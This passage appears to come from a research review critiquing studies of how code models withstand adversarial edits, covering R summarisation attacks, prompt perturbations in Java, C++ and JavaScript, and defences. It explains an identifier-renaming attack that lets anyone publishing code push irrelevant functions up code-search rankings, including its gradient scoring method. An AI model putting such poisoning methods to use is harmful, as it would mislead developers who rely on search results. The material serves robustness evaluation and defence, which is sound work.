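Both measures give rare tokens higher scores, and the effect is much stronger for importance because it divides by two counts. The invented numbers below compare identifiers with `@`, an operator that extracts a part, called a slot, from some R objects.

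| | Identifiers | `@` |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences (n) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Attacks (a) | 1,000 | 8 |
| Successes (s) | 400 | 6 |
| Successes per attack (s / a) | 40% | 75% |
| Normalised success rate | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Importance | 0.00004 | 0.075 |

By this formula, `@` is nearly 1,900 times as important as identifiers, although identifiers account for 400 of the 406 successes. The real results show the same tendency. In the chart by Zhao and colleagues, the types with the highest normalised success rates are `@`, slots, `&` and `switch`, all much rarer than identifiers, which are not among the 25 types shown.

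The importance chart nevertheless ranks identifiers first, which the stated formula can't produce. The number of successful attacks, s, can't exceed the number of attempts, a, so importance is at most 1/n, where n is the number of occurrences in the dataset. The chart's scale runs to 0.035. For identifiers to reach even 0.03, they would have to occur no more than 33 times in the whole dataset, and a single long function can contain that many.

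Zhao and colleagues must have used a different formula or scale for this chart. The highest-ranked types are identifiers, commas, equals signs, named or default arguments, closing brackets, calls and strings, which are among the most common elements of R code. The chart would look much like this if it showed each type's share of all successful attacks. In that case, identifiers may have come first partly because R code contains so many of them.

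The second label on the chart appears to be a comma, although the text calls it a backtick. Commas are very common in R and backticks are fairly rare, so the finding about backticks may be a misreading of the chart.

A better measure would be successes per attack, with a confidence interval. For the 6 successes in 8 attacks on `@` in the example, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 41% to 93%, so a few attacks give only a rough estimate for a rare token. The attack should also change one token at a time. In *CodeAttack*, the attack on CodeT5 changed an average of 5 to 10 tokens per function, depending on the language. When several edits together lower the score, it is unclear which token was responsible, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they decided.

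### Why the equals sign ranks so high

Zhao and colleagues attribute the equals sign's rank to its use in assigning values to variables. R has two common ways to do this, `x = 5` and `x <- 5`, and Docs.rs' *tree-sitter-r 1.0.1* lists `=` and `<-` as separate operators. R also uses the equals sign to name function arguments. In an example on RDocumentation, the parser treats the equals sign in `mutate(y = x + 1)` as part of an argument, not an assignment.

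The importance chart suggests that this second use mattered more. The arrow `<-` ranks only about twentieth, while `default_argument`, which seems to mark named arguments, ranks directly below the equals sign. The attack therefore probably damaged function calls more often than assignments.

Such edits can easily break R code. For example, `mean(x, na.rm = TRUE)` calculates an average while ignoring missing values. Deleting the equals sign stops the line from parsing. Doubling it leaves a line that parses but normally stops with an error, because R looks for a variable called `na.rm`. Removing a comma or a closing bracket also usually breaks the code, and CodeAttack's filters allow such edits.

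Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of the edited R functions still parsed or ran. Their chart of normalised success rates includes a type called `ERROR`, the parser's label for code it can't parse, so at least some of the code they analysed did not parse. The attack may have broken that code, or the R grammar may not have covered the original. The high ranks of the equals sign and bracket therefore show at most that damaged punctuation can mislead the summariser, not how it handles R code that still works.

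The claim about identifiers has better support from other research. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, misleading names halved CodeT5's summarisation score. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that newer large models rely on names too. Hiding the names lowered scores for summarising individual methods by about 9 to 12 points on average. Summaries of competitive-programming code were more stable, because names such as `a` and `n` already reveal little.

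The same could be true of some R code. A renaming attack can remove little information from an analysis script full of names like `x` and `df`, but more from a package function with an argument called `confidence_level`. The attack might therefore harm summaries of scripts less than summaries of the package functions in this study.

### Later work on R

Zhao and colleagues planned to compare how the attack affects different languages. The larger R study that Zhao and Fard published later in 2024 did not include an attack, but its results would help in designing one. CodeT5 scored 17.61 on base R, 16.64 on tidyverse code and 15.42 on the two combined. A tester should report the attack's results separately for each style, because a mixture could hide a difference between them, and should cut the larger tidyverse set to the size of the base R set.

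Esmaeili and colleagues, from the same laboratory, studied more efficient ways to adapt models to R. They used CodeT5, CodeLlama and two general language models. LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of additional weights, gave the best results for both summarisation and code generation. They asked about performance on unedited code, so the study does not show whether models adapted this way are robust in R.

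*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) gives some reason to test this. It replaced function and variable names with random ones and had a language model grade the summaries. A 7-billion-parameter model adapted with LoRA lost 15.2% of its score, while a version that also received a graph of the code's structure lost only 0.3%. A similar graph might help in R, but only if the tool that builds it can distinguish variables from data frame columns.

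More recent work on R has also focused on correctness. *DARE* (2026) introduced RStatBench, a set of 100 statistical analysis tasks for AI agents, on topics from regression to survival analysis. *DARE* ran real R scripts to obtain the correct outputs and checked each task by hand. The benchmark does not test robustness, but a tester could edit the original scripts, run them again and keep only the edits that leave the output unchanged. This would check that the edited code still works, which the 2024 attack did not do, and it would cover analysis scripts instead of package functions.

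No comparable attack on a code summariser appears to exist for Julia, Lua or Racket. The later multi-language study by Rabbi and colleagues does not include R, but it avoids the main weakness of the R comparison by testing the same models in Java, C++ and JavaScript.

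## Code generation compared in Java, C++ and JavaScript

Rabbi and colleagues gave six models the same programming problems in Java, C++ and JavaScript, edited the prompts at random, and checked whether the generated code still passed its tests. They conclude that robustness depends on the programming language and can't be judged from one language alone. They also rank Java as the most resilient of the three and C++ as the most fragile. Their tables support the first conclusion better than the ranking.

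### Making the languages comparable

The 164 problems come from HumanEval-X, whose tests proved too weak. It has about seven tests per problem, and a slow recursive Fibonacci function can pass them all but time out when computing the 90th number. EvalPlus, a stricter suite for the same problems, averages 764 tests per problem but exists only in Python. Three researchers translated it into Java, C++ and JavaScript, taking one language each. They dropped tests that had no equivalent in the new language and corrected 30 to 50 of the reference solutions in each language. The resulting suite, EvalPlus-X, averages 748 tests per problem in Java, 723 in C++ and 710 in JavaScript.

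The edits are adapted from ReCode, the Python benchmark described earlier. A docstring is the comment that tells the model what the function should do.

| Part of the prompt | Types of edit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | Typing errors, synonyms, translation into another language and back |
| Function name | 7 | Swapped letters, a synonym, a different naming style |
| Syntax | 6 | A renamed variable, a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, code that never runs |
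| Layout | 6 | Blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, a long line split in two |

Each language gets 28 of the 29 edit types, because the naming-style change depends on the language's own convention. Each type has five variants, which gives 140 edited prompts per problem. The model writes the whole function for docstring and name edits, but for syntax and layout edits it is given roughly the first half of the reference solution and has to finish it.

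Some edits had to be adapted to each language. To change one word in a function name, the script first split the name at capitals in Java and JavaScript (`getPositive`) and at underscores in C++ (`get_positive`). Parsers for each language found the code names inside docstrings so that the script would not change them.

The edits changed the prompts by similar amounts in all three languages. The average similarity between original and edited docstrings was 0.93 in each (identical texts score 1). Two people also rated 100 pairs of prompts per language for similarity of meaning, and their average score was about 0.95 out of 1. However, their agreement was weak, with Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some edits also may not preserve the meaning of the prompt. One changed a request for strings that start with a given prefix into a request for those that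 "start get down with a given impart prefix".

### Results by model and type of edit

All six models are open and have at most about 7 billion parameters. InCoder and CodeGen date from 2022, while Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are newer. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved before any edit, in the order Java / C++ / JavaScript.

| Model | Writing the whole function | Finishing a half-written one |
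|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1B | 2 / 8 / 7 | 32 / 9 / 37 |
| InCoder-6B | 11 / 10 / 12 | 45 / 14 / 44 |
| CodeGen-2B | 14 / 12 / 11 | 56 / 13 / 39 |
| CodeGen-6B | 15 / 13 / 14 | 55 / 20 / 44 |
| Magicoder-7B | 63 / 55 / 51 | 86 / 61 / 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55 / 57 / 60 | 77 / 63 / 68 |

The next table gives the robust drop over five variants as a percentage of the starting score. Each figure is an average across edits of one type, and the order of languages is the same.

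| Model | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1B | 88 / 71 / 60 | 92 / 66 / 29 | 31 / 80 / 36 | 53 / 73 / 33 |
| InCoder-6B | 78 / 48 / 60 | 64 / 41 / 46 | 42 / 68 / 38 | 36 / 57 / 31 |
| CodeGen-2B | 56 / 57 / 64 | 40 / 53 / 45 | 43 / 62 / 46 | 35 / 38 / 28 |
| CodeGen-6B | 66 / 50 / 63 | 64 / 41 / 44 | 49 / 64 / 45 | 37 / 46 / 37 |
| Magicoder-7B | 33 / 32 / 41 | 19 / 19 / 24 | 34 / 26 / 29 | 9 / 17 / 10 |
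| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52 / 34 / 42 | 45 / 20 / 33 | 29 / 39 / 43 | 10 / 19 / 19 |

Every model lost some of its score in every language. Larger models were not reliably more robust. CodeGen-6B lost a larger share than CodeGen-2B in 7 of the 12 comparisons and a smaller share in 5. Magicoder, which is about the same size as CodeGen-6B, lost a smaller share in all 12, so training seems to have mattered more than size here.

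### Whether Java is the most resilient

C++ looks most fragile when the edits change syntax or layout, but when they change docstrings or function names, Java has the largest drop for four of the six models. Rabbi and colleagues contradict themselves about Java, calling it the most resilient language but also writing that the stronger models suffer their largest drops in it.

Averaging the robust drops over models and types of edit does not produce a stable ranking either. The averages below are calculated from the paper's tables.

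| Scoring | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variants, EvalPlus-X tests | 46% | 47% | 39% |
| All five variants, older HumanEval-X tests | 42% | 41% | 40% |
| Three of five variants, EvalPlus-X tests | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| All five variants, EvalPlus-X tests, two newest models only | 29% | 26% | 30% |

Java isn't the most robust language in any row, and C++ is the most robust of the three for the two newest models. Their results deserve more weight, because the older models solved few C++ problems to begin with. Even with half the solution in the prompt, the older models solved only 9% to 20%, or about 15 to 33 problems.

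That low score is odd, because giving CodeGen-2B half a solution raised its score from 14% to 56% in Java but only from 12% to 13% in C++. The model may be poor at continuing C++ code, or the script may have cut or joined the C++ code badly. Reading a few dozen failed programs would show which, and whether the large C++ drops measure robustness.

Two other results look more like problems with the experiment than weaknesses of the models:

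- Splitting one long line in two cut CodeGen-2B's Java score from 56% to 2%, and CodeGen-6B and InCoder-1B fell almost as far. InCoder-6B lost only 6 points. With the older tests, the average Java layout scores of the three affected models are 5 to 8 points higher, about as much as if the collapse had not happened. The cause may therefore lie in how the new tests ran. Without the collapse, Java would look more robust to layout changes.
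- Inserting code that never runs cut Magicoder's Java score from 86% to 4%, while the other syntax edits cost it 19% to 26% of its score. The paper's JavaScript example of such code is a loop that begins with `while (false)`. Java's compiler rejects this loop because its body can never run. If the script put the same loop into Java prompts, those programs would fail whatever the model wrote. JavaScript allows the loop, yet Magicoder's score there still fell from 74% to 9%, so this can't be the only cause.

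Rabbi and colleagues say that the stricter tests expose many more failures than the older ones, but no starting score is more than 3 points lower with them. For Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all 12 starting scores are exactly 2 points higher with the older tests, and most of the scores after editing are 2 or 3 points higher. These gaps would normally vary more if the scores had been measured separately, so the older-test figures for these two models are weak evidence.

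### How much of the drop is sampling noise

The paper describes both greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.2. According to the paper, identical prompts can produce different outputs because the temperature is above zero, which suggests that the models sampled their answers rather than using greedy decoding.

One edit adds a blank line after the docstring, so its five variants are identical and its losses give a rough idea of how many failures are due to chance. Magicoder lost 6% of its score in Java, 16% in C++ and 5% in JavaScript, and Qwen2.5-Coder lost 12%, 17% and 17%. These losses also include any effect of the blank line itself. In C++ they are nearly as large as the average drop for all layout edits, so much of that drop may have little to do with layout.

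Results under the milder three-out-of-five rule support the same conclusion. Magicoder's drop after function-name edits shrinks from 19% to 1% in both Java and C++, so the model could still solve most of the problems it had solved before under most variants. *CREME* (2025), a study of how to make code models more robust, deals with random variation by keeping only prompts whose pass rate falls by at least 0.3. Rerunning the unedited prompts would be a better control for comparing languages.

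### Features linked to failure

Rabbi and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish the edited prompts on which a model failed. They considered only problems that the model had solved before the edit, and measured 18 features of each case. Some describe the prompt, such as the share of the docstring that changed. Others describe the code, such as its length, its complexity and how far it differs from the reference solution. For each feature and language, they calculated

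impact = p × (m_fail − m_all) / σ

where p is the share of cases that failed, m_fail is the feature's average among failures, m_all is its average over all cases, and σ is its standard deviation.

For docstring and function-name edits, several features had impact scores of about 0.10 to 0.15 in Java, while the scores in C++ were mostly between 0.05 and 0.11. The JavaScript scores are reported inconsistently, as the highest in one passage and close to zero in another. Some of the highest scores in Java belong to features that measure how much the generated code changed. This does little to explain the failures, since unchanged correct code will pass again.

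The scores are also hard to compare between languages, because the formula depends on the failure rate twice. The average over all cases includes the failures, so the formula is equivalent to

impact = p × (1 − p) × (m_fail − m_pass) / σ

where m_pass is the average among successes. Suppose failures and successes differ by half a standard deviation in two languages. If 10% of cases fail in one language and 50% in the other, the impact scores are 0.045 and 0.125. The second language appears almost three times as sensitive to the feature, although the feature separates failures from successes equally well in both. Reporting the difference (m_fail − m_pass) / σ on its own would avoid this.

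### Repairing the docstrings

Correcting a damaged docstring first might keep it from misleading a model. Rabbi and colleagues had Magicoder correct the spelling and grammar of the edited docstrings, then generate code from the corrected versions. The table gives percentages of all problems, again requiring five correct variants. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
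|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original docstring | 63 | 55 | 51 |
| Solved with the edited docstring | 42 | 37 | 30 |
| Newly solved after repair | 7.4 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Newly failed after repair | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Net gain | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 |

The repair recovered about a third of the loss in JavaScript but very little in Java and C++. These gains are uncertain, because generating the code a second time would change some results in both directions even without the repair.

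Correcting the text helped most with damage such as stray spaces and wrong letters. It helped little with synonyms and back-translation, which leave grammatical sentences with no obvious errors to correct. Sometimes the correction moved the docstring further from its original meaning.

Repair can work better when someone supplies the missing information. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added contradictions, gaps and vague wording to specifications for code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. In one of their methods, a model finds statements that seem to conflict and an engineer confirms which one is right. This improved accuracy by 22.3% on contradictory specifications for small designs. The result is not directly comparable with the docstring repair because these defects change or remove meaning.

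### Whether one language is enough

Rabbi and colleagues are right that results from a single language can mislead. After function-name edits, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 45% of its score in Java and 20% in C++. This 25-point gap is larger than the rough margin of error of 13 points, based on about 90 solved problems in each language. But Magicoder lost 19% in both languages, so the gap depends on the model and not only the languages. Qwen2.5-Coder's gap also shrinks to 7 points under the milder scoring rule.

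The study gives some support to using Java results to identify a clearly more robust model, but not to using them to predict the size of the drop in other languages. Magicoder had the smallest drop in Java, C++ and JavaScript for docstring, function-name and layout edits. For syntax edits, Qwen2.5-Coder had the smallest drop in Java but ranked second in C++ and fourth in JavaScript. The ranking of the four older models varied more between languages.

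None of the three languages is low-resource, so even this limited agreement may not extend to R or Julia. The study also leaves out Python, and published Python figures are not directly comparable with its results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes the ReCode results for Python, combines the worst results across all edits of a type, while Rabbi and colleagues average the results. The Python drops would therefore look larger even if the models were equally robust.

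Random edits also reveal little about what a search for harmful edits could achieve. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* replaced words in 900 descriptions of Java tasks with related words, trying the closest rewordings first and stopping when the generated code behaved differently. For three older models, the first rewording that caused a failure changed about 1.1 words on average. Some replacements altered the meaning, such as "protagonist" for "character", so not every failure was a model error. Still, a test with five random variants could easily miss a one-word change that causes a failure.

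### Rewording prompts in languages with little public code

The closest recent test in a language with little public code uses Verilog. Joel and colleagues count it among the specialised languages for which training data is scarce, partly because companies keep their circuit designs private. In *VeriLadder*, Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) had a model reword specifications using different words, a different sentence structure, or a different format, such as a table. The rewordings changed a median of 81% of the tokens. Two other models then wrote circuits from the reworded specifications, and a formal checker tested whether each circuit behaved exactly like the original.

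On a sample of 1,460 designs, Claude Haiku 5.5 produced an equivalent circuit in 93.5% to 94.4% of attempts, depending on the kind of rewording, and Qwen3-Coder-30B did so in 69.9% to 72.2%. The kind of rewording made almost no difference to either model's success rate. These figures are success rates, not drops from a score on the original wording, so they can't be compared with the figures for Java. The gap between the models is also biased, because a rewording entered the dataset only if Haiku had built the right circuit from it.

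Rajabi and colleagues added a test that researchers could use in any comparison of languages. They changed one fact in each specification, for example making an adder stop at 254 instead of 255, and checked whether the model followed the change. Haiku followed it in 86.6% of attempts and wrote the original circuit in 6.4%. Qwen3-Coder followed it in 58.2% and wrote the original circuit in 13.9%. A model that ignores the details of a prompt and writes the usual program will look robust to rewording. This could happen more often in a language where the model has learned only a few standard programs.

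Results from Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, look much worse. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), models translated mathematical statements and reworded versions of them into Lean. The two translations were equivalent in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and most mismatches occurred because at least one translation did not compile. A model that often writes invalid Lean will score badly on this measure even if the rewording has no effect, a problem that attack success rate avoids.

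*Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) presents 33 edits for testing systems that translate COBOL, an old business language whose code is mostly private, into Java. These edits change the code that the model reads, and many have no equivalent in Python. For instance, COBOL names can switch between capital and small letters, and the older COBOL format limits lines to 72 characters. Some edits require converting a program out of that format and back, which can unintentionally move other line breaks. To limit such side effects, Ackerman and colleagues edit the original text directly wherever they can.

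## Code search and summarisation compared across several languages

In code search and summarisation, the model reads existing code, so an attack can rename identifiers in that code instead of rewording a prompt. Studies of these two tasks cover some languages that Rabbi and colleagues left out, including Go, PHP and Ruby, which has the least data of any language in CodeSearchNet.

### How the code search attack works

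Many search tools convert each function in advance into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They then embed the query and rank the functions by cosine similarity to it. *Vulnerable Code Search* renames identifiers in an irrelevant function until its embedding moves close to that of a chosen query. Anyone who can add code to the searched collection, for example by publishing a repository, could carry out this attack.

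In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the function writes a table to a file. The attack renames `write_fits` to `load_fast` and changes several other names. The function's similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the small model used to compute the attack. It also rises from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger and was not used to compute the attack.

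At each place where a token occurs in an identifier, the attack uses the small model to calculate a gradient, which shows how the similarity would change if the token's vector moved slightly. The estimated effect of replacing the token is

influence = (e_new − e_old) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

where e_old and e_new are the vectors of the old and new tokens, and g₁ to gₖ are the gradients at the token's k occurrences. The attack can therefore rank thousands of replacements without running the model on each one. It adds a bonus for tokens that are close to a word in the query, because search models favour code that shares words with the query. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so the attack repeats the process five times and keeps the version with the highest similarity.

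A new name must replace the old one everywhere, differ from the other new names, and contain at least as many underscores or capitals as the old one. The attack also preserves the shape of the syntax tree. In R, these constraints would not guarantee that the program behaves the same, as the earlier example of renaming `cutoff` to `age` showed.

### The same tasks in five languages

To compare languages, *Vulnerable Code Search* used the 164 HumanEval-X tasks. In each language, it paired task descriptions with solutions to other tasks, then renamed identifiers to bring each pair closer together. It used CodeT5+ to guide the renaming and measured the results on Nomic-embed-code and OASIS. In *OASIS*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained the model of that name to distinguish functions from the same project, which often share many words.

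The table gives the mean gain in cosine similarity, multiplied by 100. The last two columns give the rank correlation, also multiplied by 100, between the gains on CodeT5+ and those on each larger model.

| Language | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on OASIS | Gain on Nomic | Correlation with OASIS | Correlation with Nomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27.70 | 12.41 | 26.47 | 56.00 | 55.48 |
| C++ | 24.40 | 14.46 | 26.13 | 49.62 | 48.40 |
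| Java | 24.10 | 15.41 | 28.10 | 47.71 | 45.77 |
| JavaScript | 28.58 | 16.16 | 30.76 | 52.89 | 49.83 |
| Go | 27.95 | 16.86 | 29.79 | 51.52 | 48.32 |

The attack worked in all five languages. JavaScript and Go had the two largest gains on every model, but the smallest gain was in Java on CodeT5+, Python on OASIS and C++ on Nomic.

Some of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Each language has 26,896 pairs, but they all come from 164 descriptions and 164 solutions. If the pairs are only as informative as 164 independent observations, the margin of error on a difference between two languages is about 1.3 points on OASIS and 2.2 on Nomic. Python's 4.5-point difference from Go on OASIS is well outside that margin, but its 0.3-point difference from C++ on Nomic is not.

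A similarity gain also doesn't show how much the search results worsened, because that depends on the gap between the right function's similarity to the query and a typical irrelevant function's. *Vulnerable Code Search* reports this gap for two other datasets, CosQA (web queries about Python) and CLARC (C and C++ code). The table shows the average gain as a share of the gap, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) before and after the attack modified 10% of the irrelevant functions for each query. Voyage-code-3 is a commercial model.

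| Model | CosQA: share of gap closed | CosQA: MRR | CLARC: share of gap closed | CLARC: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 116% | 74 → 2 | 98% | 59 → 2 |
| OASIS | 85% | 81 → 6 | 42% | 87 → 66 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 99% | 83 → 6 | 51% | 86 → 56 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 81% | 87 → 10 | 41% | 87 → 61 |

Most of the difference between Python on CosQA and C++ on CLARC, which makes C++ look much safer, probably comes from the datasets. HumanEval-X uses the same tasks in both languages, and there the gain in Python was smaller than in C++ on OASIS, about equal on Nomic and only 3 points larger on CodeT5+. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that the attack is generally more effective on Python code. The test does not report the gap for each language, so it can't show which language's search results would suffer most.

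The test behind these MRR figures is also harsh, because each query searches its own pool of functions modified to match it. In a more realistic test, 20 Python queries shared one collection of 500 functions, and the attack added one modified function per query. OASIS's MRR fell by 12 points instead of 75, and the right function was in the top five as often as before the attack.

### Why attacks transfer more predictably in Python

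The gains on CodeT5+ predict those on the larger models better in Python than in any other language tested. The paper's hypothesis is that Python dominates the training data, so different models learn more robust and consistent representations of it.

Wide variation in the gains can raise a correlation, but it doesn't fully explain this result. The typical error in predicting a gain on OASIS from the gain on CodeT5+, calculated from the reported spreads and correlations, is about 4.1 points in Python and 5.1 to 5.4 in the other languages. Gains on Nomic are also most predictable in Python.

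The cause is still uncertain. *Vulnerable Code Search* acknowledges that most of the models' makers have not published their training data. The models may also have seen HumanEval's original Python solutions more often than the translations. Whatever the cause, predictability does not make the models robust, and it helps attackers, who can tell from a small model which Python edits are likely to work on a large one.

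### Large models and the role of names

*Vulnerable Code Search* also tested two large general-purpose models that have since been superseded. Each model had to pick the function that matched a description from a set. The attack modified two of the wrong functions, again using CodeT5+. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Rust | TypeScript |
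|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 → 81 | 92 → 70 | 94 → 73 | 92 → 78 | 99 → 83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95 → 79 | 92 → 72 | 95 → 77 | 95 → 80 | 98 → 82 |

Rust, which Joel and colleagues treat as low-resource, had the smallest drop on both models. This is weak evidence that Rust is safer, because the paper's summary of its datasets lists only three of the five languages, leaving the number of queries per language unclear. If each language had 100 queries, the 8-point difference between Rust and C++ on GPT-5.4-mini would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

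The attack affected these large models much less when it ignored naming style. In Python, for example, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 93% without the naming-style rule and 81% with it. The rule made little difference to how well the attack fooled the embedding models. A test of large models in R would therefore need a style rule that suits R.

Edits can also make code search worse when they are not aimed at a particular query. *CLARC* (2026) found that search performance dropped dramatically when names in C and C++ code were replaced with neutral or random ones. General-purpose embedding models also did poorly on the low-level languages Assembly and WebAssembly, even without an attack.

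Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026) had more reassuring results in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, where the best models were robust to changes in style, comments and identifiers. They tested 17 models on finding functions that do the same thing as a given piece of code, in five widely used languages. Rewriting the code in a standard style improved weak models' results by up to 29%. But they did not choose these changes to mislead the models, and the query was code instead of a short description, so the models had more than names to match.

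Their results on unedited code also show that a difference between languages can disappear with a stronger model. On solutions to programming problems, 63% of UniXcoder's top 50 results were correct in Python, 50% in Java and 22% in C++. For the largest version of Qwen3 Embedding, a much newer model, 99% to 100% were correct in all three languages.

### Summarisation in six languages, including Ruby

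The main multi-language studies of summarisation are older and use smaller models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, tested four models on the six CodeSearchNet languages with four kinds of edit:

- The signature attack replaces the function's name with a random word.
- The subtree attack deletes a random part of the syntax tree.
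- Two reconstruction attacks reorder the tokens by walking through the tree either branch by branch or level by level.

None of the attacks searches for the most harmful edit. Only the signature attack can preserve what the code does, provided that any calls to the function are changed too. The table shows the relative drop in BLEU under this attack, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Ruby | JavaScript | Go | Python | Java | PHP |
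|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 17% | 30% | 34% | 21% | 0% | 42% |
| PLBART | 24% | 28% | 35% | 20% | −4% | 39% |
| CodeT5 | 20% | 26% | 31% | 21% | 0% | 41% |
| UniXcoder | 31% | 38% | 40% | 23% | 1% | 51% |

The Java summarisation results are probably wrong. GraphCodeBERT's score was 18.72 both before and after the attack, and PLBART's score rose. But the same attack lowered PLBART's BLEU score from 83 to 65 on Java-to-C# translation. The summarisation script may have failed to find the names of Java methods.

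Chen and colleagues write that the models excel at summarising PHP under every kind of edit, and suggest that this is because there is more PHP data. But under the signature attack, PHP had the largest drop in score on every model. PHP starts with the highest scores, which may have hidden how much it lost.

Ruby has the fewest training examples but not the largest drops. Among the languages other than Java, it had the smallest or second-smallest drop on every model, close to Python's. Under the reconstruction attacks, Ruby's drop was the smallest of all six languages in five of eight comparisons, but those attacks scramble the code, so they measure tolerance of damaged input. The subtree attack changed the Ruby scores by about 3% or less.

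Ruby's low starting scores, 12 to 15 points, may make it look more robust than it is. If unrelated summaries scored 8 points in every language, as in the earlier example, CodeT5 would have lost 43% of its score above that floor in Ruby, 35% in Python and 59% in PHP, making Ruby look somewhat more fragile than Python but less fragile than PHP. The Ruby test set is also small, with 1,261 functions to Python's 14,918.

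An experiment by Ahmed and Devanbu (2021), in *Multilingual training for Software Engineering*, also suggests that Ruby is not unusual. They trained and tested CodeBERT on code in which every identifier was replaced with the same token. This lowered the BLEU score by 37% in Ruby, 35% in JavaScript, 39% in Java and 36% in Python. Hiding keywords, operators and separators instead lowered it by 8% in Ruby, 6% in JavaScript and 1% or less in Java and Python. Because they retrained the model each time, the experiment shows how much useful information names carry, not how easily a wrong name misleads the model.

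*Understanding Code Semantics* (2023) found that disrupting function and variable names had little effect on the summaries of a properly trained CodeT5 in Java, Python and JavaScript. This is hard to reconcile with the signature attack, which lowered CodeT5's score by about a fifth in Python and a quarter in JavaScript, or with the tests by Shen and colleagues, where misleading names halved its score.

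### ACCENT's results in Java and Python

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents ACCENT, an attack that renames identifiers to lower a model's BLEU score. For each identifier, ACCENT finds the five names closest in meaning and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It then renames the two or three identifiers that both affect the score strongly and relate closely to the function's content. It replaces single-letter names with other letters.

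The table shows BLEU scores before and after ACCENT renamed up to two identifiers. The attacked models are mostly networks trained from scratch on one language. CSCG is trained to generate both comments and code, while Rencos also looks up similar functions in the training data.

| Model | Java | Relative drop | Python | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 → 13.08 | 63% | 30.83 → 18.30 | 41% |
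| Transformer | 44.58 → 13.23 | 70% | 33.15 → 18.87 | 43% |
| Graph network | 39.41 → 16.44 | 58% | 31.24 → 19.38 | 38% |
| CSCG | 42.39 → 8.85 | 79% | 30.82 → 11.90 | 61% |
| Rencos | 44.00 → 40.68 | 8% | 33.34 → 31.02 | 7% |

Java had the larger drop on every model, whereas CodeAttack caused a larger drop in Python than in Java on all three of its models. The two studies used different attacks, models and datasets, any of which could explain the opposite results.

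Random renaming also lowered the Transformer's score more in Java (39%) than in Python (22%), so ACCENT's search is not the only reason for the gap. This control is imperfect because only about 31% of the randomly edited Java programs and 27% of the Python ones were valid code. Zhou and colleagues also define "success rate" as the relative drop in score multiplied by the share of valid edits, so their figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense.

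ACCENT causes much larger performance drops in Java and Python than the signature attack does in Ruby, but this doesn't show that models are more robust in Ruby, because the signature attack changes one name at random, while ACCENT picks the most harmful names it can find.

### Defences tested in the same language

All three attack studies tried to train more robust models. Zhou and colleagues hid random identifiers during training so that the model would rely on them less. Under attack, the Transformer's score rose from 13.23 to 40.10 in Java and from 18.87 to 28.65 in Python, with almost no change on unedited code. These gains recovered 86% of the score lost to the attack in Java and 68% in Python. The graph network recovered only 14% in Java and 35% in Python, so which language benefited more depended on the model.

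Chen and colleagues added attacked functions to the training data. In Ruby, this recovered between 27% (PLBART) and 73% (GraphCodeBERT) of the performance lost to the signature attack. Robustness in Ruby improved with more attacked examples, so this defence may be limited in languages with few labelled functions.

*Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that trains models on progressively harder-to-read versions of code. It improved summaries of both hard-to-read and original code.

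These gains may shrink when the attacker adapts. *Vulnerable Code Search* trained CodeT5+ on a mix of attacked and ordinary Python examples. Attacks made for the old model then raised similarity by only 4 points instead of 40, and search quality stayed the same. But a new attack made for the retrained model raised similarity by 35 points. Training on attacked examples alone cut that to 7 points, but the model lost more than half its MRR. A test of a defence in R should therefore include a new attack made for the defended model.

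### How far Ruby can stand in for a scarce language

Researchers often use Ruby to represent low-resource languages. Chen, Fard and colleagues chose it for *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2022) because it ranked high among such languages in a developer survey and earlier studies had used it. Neither reason is evidence that models behave the same way on Ruby as on R or Racket.

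Ruby is scarce mainly in labelled data. The pre-training data for CodeBERT and CodeT5 included Ruby, whereas CodeT5 had not been pre-trained on R before the R study. Ruby isn't scarce for OASIS, which was trained on millions of Ruby pairs. Gao and colleagues list about 4.5 million, but the percentage beside that count implies 8.3 million, so some rows of their table are probably mixed up. OASIS searches Ruby slightly better than Python, with an MRR of 75.5 compared with 73.7. *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023) classes Ruby as high-resource for clone detection, the task of finding functions that do the same thing.

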